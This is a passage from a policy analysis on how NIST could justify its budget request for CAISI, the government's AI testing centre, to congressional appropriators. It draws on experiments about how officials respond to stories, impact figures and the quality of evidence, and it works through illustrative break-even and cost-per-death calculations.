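A company that expects a free government test may do less testing itself. OMB tells analysts to count only the gain over what would have happened without the programme, or to record the displaced work as a cost. If companies would have achieved a quarter of the risk reduction from CAISI's tests through their own work, the tests would have to lower the chance of a $1 billion disaster by 2.1 percentage points, rather than 1.6, to break even.

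AI companies have at least promised a lot of safety work that public spending could displace. Gan notes that in 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on keeping superintelligent AI under control. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that AI companies do too little safety research because it has high upfront costs, competitors share much of the benefit, and the companies are racing for market share. Trout works for an AI insurance company and proposes making developers buy insurance, but economists also argue that companies in many industries do too little research when others share the benefit.

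If he is right, public money can pay for work that no company would do alone, such as designing a test that every developer can use. Government testing probably displaces company testing least for classified weapons tests and most for general tests of what a model can do. It might also lead companies to test more, since a developer may prefer to fix a flaw before officials find it. CAISI could ask developers each year which tests they dropped or added because of its work.

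## How legislators respond to numbers, stories and expert information

Even if CAISI had a good estimate of how much harm it prevents, appropriators might ignore it. Experiments with legislators and other officials give some idea of how appropriators would react, although few involved real budgets and only one seems to have been about AI.

### Emails about AI to 7,300 state legislators

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) describes an experiment in which two Purdue University researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. Each office received one of six emails at random. Two contained a story, two offered expert information with a fact sheet, and two only described the think tank. In each pair, one email was about technological competition and the other was about ethics. One story was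 about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on the links, or registered for or attended a webinar on AI. Compared with the plain email, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories raised it by 34 per cent. The researchers treat the two as equally effective.

Schiff and Schiff (2024) report in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* that the ethical version of their email did as well with legislators of both parties as the version about competition. This result suggests that NIST and its outside supporters had alternatives to the competitiveness argument they relied on when they asked Congress for money in 2026. But neither version was about the risk of a catastrophe, and the researchers sent the emails a year before ChatGPT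 came out.

The percentages are relative increases, so the absolute change may be small. If 3 in 100 offices had responded to the plain email, an increase of 34 per cent would mean about 4 in 100. An assistant may also have made the click, which takes a few seconds and commits nobody to anything, whereas an appropriator who funds a request has to take money from something else.

Stories seem to attract attention on other subjects too. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials of emails about substance use, with 5,946 to 11,212 messages in each. Representative Obernolte similarly cited the recent attack on Hugging Face to argue for a larger CAISI.

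Changing a legislator's position is harder. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four field experiments in two state legislatures, none of which found a detectable effect. In separate research, Zelizer briefed about 75 legislators in a southern state on real bills and tracked their positions. He was more hopeful in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, where he described lawmakers taking cues from their best-informed colleagues. If so, an estimate of what CAISI achieves might need to convince only the two or three members the others trust on AI.

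### Ten times the benefit for twice the money

Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, tested how much more officials would pay for a programme that did more good. Their 191 participants came from 22 US federal agencies, and most held senior jobs that involved evidence about government programmes.

Each official read about six invented programmes and chose the highest cost at which each would be worth funding, from less than $1,000 to $1 billion. The programmes varied in how many people they reached, how long the effects lasted, and whether they changed the final outcome or only an earlier step. For example, a programme that changed an earlier step might get people to click on an advertisement for a health group, with a note that 1 in 100 of them would join. Multiplying these features together gave a programme's total impact.

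Officials valued a programme with ten times the impact only about twice as much. This is an elasticity of 0.33, whereas valuing programmes in proportion to their impact would give an elasticity of 1.

Two aids increased the elasticity. Putting a stronger and a weaker version of the same programme side by side raised it by 0.26, and converting each possible total cost into a yearly cost per person who benefited raised it by 0.20. The officials could have worked out the yearly cost themselves from the information they already had. The table shows the amounts the elasticities imply.

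| Increase in impact | Increase in value, no aid | Side by side | Cost per person who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.1 times | 3.9 times | 3.4 times |
| 100 times | 4.6 times | 15 times | 11 times |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 times | 60 times | 38 times |

Even with an aid, the officials' valuations of programmes were, overall, far from proportional to impact. The most responsive quarter of officials valued programmes roughly in proportion to impact, while the least responsive quarter valued a programme nearly the same as one that did 1,000 times as much good.

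The aids mainly lowered the value that officials put on weak programmes and made almost no difference to the strongest ones. An agency with a strong case therefore gains little in absolute terms from providing such a comparison, and one with a weak case has a reason to leave it out, so the committee may have to ask for it. The committee would also have to ask every time, because officials who had used an aid were no more responsive when they judged the next programme without one.

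Officials responded especially weakly to whether a programme's result was a final outcome or an earlier step towards one. When a weaker link to the outcome made a programme a tenth as effective, they valued it only about 40 per cent less. These officials knew how many clicks led to one new member, but NIST gives Congress no similar rate linking CAISI's published reports to final outcomes.

Toma and Bell told participants to assume each programme would work exactly as described. A committee considering AI testing can't assume that, and it also has to judge a small change in the probability of a disaster, which participants did not have to do. The participants were not legislators either. A parallel survey of 500 members of the public found an elasticity of 0.21, which rose to about 0.60 when people had both aids at once. Legislators who are new to a subject may be closer to the public than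 to the federal experts.

### When information reaches a real decision

The best evidence that research can change what a government does comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) told mayors about studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, which made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. But reminder letters are cheap and a mayor sees the money come in, while a committee that funds AI testing gets no such confirmation that its spending worked.

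Experiments on legislators' budget choices are rare. In *What Can Performance Information Do to Legislators?*, Demaj (2017) asked 57 Swiss state legislators to make a budget decision. Information about a programme's performance led them to move further from the existing budget, because they could see more clearly what a change would do. Demaj warns that it could also push legislators' positions further apart and make compromise harder. Better information about CAISI's performance could therefore lead some members to favour making it much larger and others to favour closing it.

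In an earlier draft, Demaj reviews what happened when the White House budget office (OMB) graded federal programmes in the 2000s. Presidents tended to propose larger increases for programmes with high scores, but two studies found that the scores had no significant effect on what Congress appropriated. This suggests that NIST should present a risk estimate first to OMB, which decides what the President asks for. Demaj also cites an experiment in which Danish city councillors wanted to give schools more money after both good and bad results, perhaps to claim credit for the good ones and avoid blame for the bad. A safety agency's budget might likewise rise both when it reports success and when there is a disaster.

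Two recent experiments gave conflicting results on whether officials care how good the evidence is. Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) surveyed 1,713 US city and county employees for *What policymakers want*. Each respondent compared pairs of invented programmes in 15-row tables covering features such as results, costs, research methods and political support.

| Feature of the programme | Increase in the chance of a recommendation, percentage points |
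|---|---|
| Large effect instead of no effect | 28 |
| Favourable instead of unfavourable politics | 8.9 |
| Low cost instead of high cost | 5.7 |
| Fits existing staff, budgets or programmes | 5.4 |
| Statistically significant result instead of an insignificant one | 4.2 |
| Randomised experiment instead of a focus group | 2.2, which could be chance |

The size of the effect mattered most to officials, and it mattered just as much when the evidence came from a focus group. Officials also rated research as more reliable when it found a large effect, even though nothing else about the research had changed, which Spohn and colleagues call a halo effect.

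Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes an experiment with more encouraging results, conducted on 232 elected local officials, such as mayors and councillors. Strong evidence from several large studies raised their support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale, while a single small study or an anecdote hardly changed it.

The designs may explain the difference. The elected officials read a message about one policy at a time, so the quality of the evidence was easy to notice, whereas in Spohn and colleagues' survey it took up a few rows out of 15. A budget justification, with its long tables, is more like the 15-row version. The samples also differ, since only 2.5 per cent of Spohn and colleagues' respondents held elected office, and only 0.7 per cent of those invited took part.

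There seems to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 that tested messages about AI risk on lawmakers. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), a survey, found that support for regulating AI rose between 2022 and 2023. Support was lower among Republicans than Democrats, though a majority of Republicans had come to favour regulation. *How new issues become polarized*, which includes a survey of 129 state legislators, examines whether AI is becoming a more partisan subject. If it is, legislators' reactions to any estimate will probably depend more on which party presents it.

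### One request written three ways

Every figure in the following illustrative request is invented except the Transportation Department's $14.2 million for each expected death avoided. A state with 10 million residents is considering a centre to test AI models, mainly to make a disaster that kills 1,000 people less likely. The centre would have 40 staff and cost $20 million a year.

| Version | What the committee reads | Strength | Likely misreading |
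|---|---|---|---|
| Staff count | 40 full-time staff for $20 million a year | Easy to check a year later | More staff must mean more safety |
| Break-even probability | Worth the cost if it lowers the yearly chance of the disaster by at least 0.14 percentage points | Connects the money to the risk | The centre is expected to achieve 0.14 points |
| Cost per resident | $2 per resident a year | Easy to grasp | A low price means good value |

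The version that gives a staff count is the most like NIST's request for CAISI. It states no benefit for members to weigh against the cost, and in Spohn and colleagues' experiment, needing new staff counted against a programme.

The break-even version needs the most careful wording. A reduction of 0.14 percentage points equals 1 in 710, which a hurried reader could mistake for the chance of the disaster itself. Percentage points are also easy to confuse with percentage changes. If the centre cut the yearly chance from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent, a supporter could call it a 20 per cent reduction and an opponent a 0.2-point one. Spohn and colleagues found that describing a large effect as a percentage change raised officials' likelihood of recommending the programme by more than 10 points. The page should therefore give the chance before and after the reduction.

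Cost per resident resembles the aid that Toma and Bell tested, but it doesn't reflect how many people benefit. They divided a programme's cost by the number of people who benefited, so the figure rose when the programme helped fewer people. The $2 would stay the same even if the centre found no flaws. It may not help supporters much either, since Spohn and colleagues found that different ways of presenting costs had little influence.

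The cost per expected death avoided is a closer match to the tested aid, but it requires an estimate of what the centre achieves. If outside experts provided estimates for both this centre and a smaller one, the committee could see the two options side by side.

| | Smaller centre | Full centre |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $8 million | $20 million |
| Yearly chance of the disaster, now 1 per cent | 0.88 per cent | 0.80 per cent |
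| Expected deaths avoided per year | 1.2 | 2 |
| Cost per expected death avoided | $6.7 million | $10 million |
| Same cost, across the experts' range | $2.7–80 million | $4–100 million |

Both centres cost less than $14.2 million per death avoided on the central estimate. However, the full centre costs $12 million more than the smaller one and avoids only 0.8 more deaths, which is $15 million per additional death avoided. The smaller centre is therefore slightly better, but a committee that saw only the full request could not know this.

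### A clear page built on a weak estimate

A table like this can make a guess look like a measurement. A figure such as $6.7 million per death suggests far more knowledge of the centre's effect than anyone has. The halo effect makes this worse, because an agency that exaggerates the benefit may also make its evidence seem better. Labels can have a similar influence. Minnesota Management and Budget's *Using Evidence to Inform Policy* reports a survey of 323 officials in three state governments, who were 22 per cent more likely to support a programme if it was labelled "evidence-based". Without the label, they showed no preference for any research method.

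Supporters of these aids can reply that the same table includes the uncertainty, since its last row shows that either centre could be a bargain or a waste of money. The page could also state the assumption that matters most. For example, the estimate for the full centre might assume that developers act on half its warnings. If they act on only a quarter, the cost per death avoided doubles to $20 million and the centre no longer passes the test.

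A page can show the range of estimates, as this reply says, but members may not use it. Some officials in Spohn and colleagues' experiment were shown the uncertainty as a confidence interval, and statistical significance still had little influence on their choices. Members could easily skip a range in the bottom row of a table. It would probably be better to say in words at the top that the full centre is worth its cost on the experts' central and high estimates, but not on their low one. None of these experiments tested that wording on a committee.

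The same survey by Minnesota Management and Budget found that officials preferred research on causes and outcomes to counts of people served, so at least some want more than output figures. But the cost per death avoided is worth printing only if independent experts have estimated the effect. CAISI has no such estimate, so the break-even figure is safer, provided the page includes a plain statement that nobody has shown the centre can reach it.
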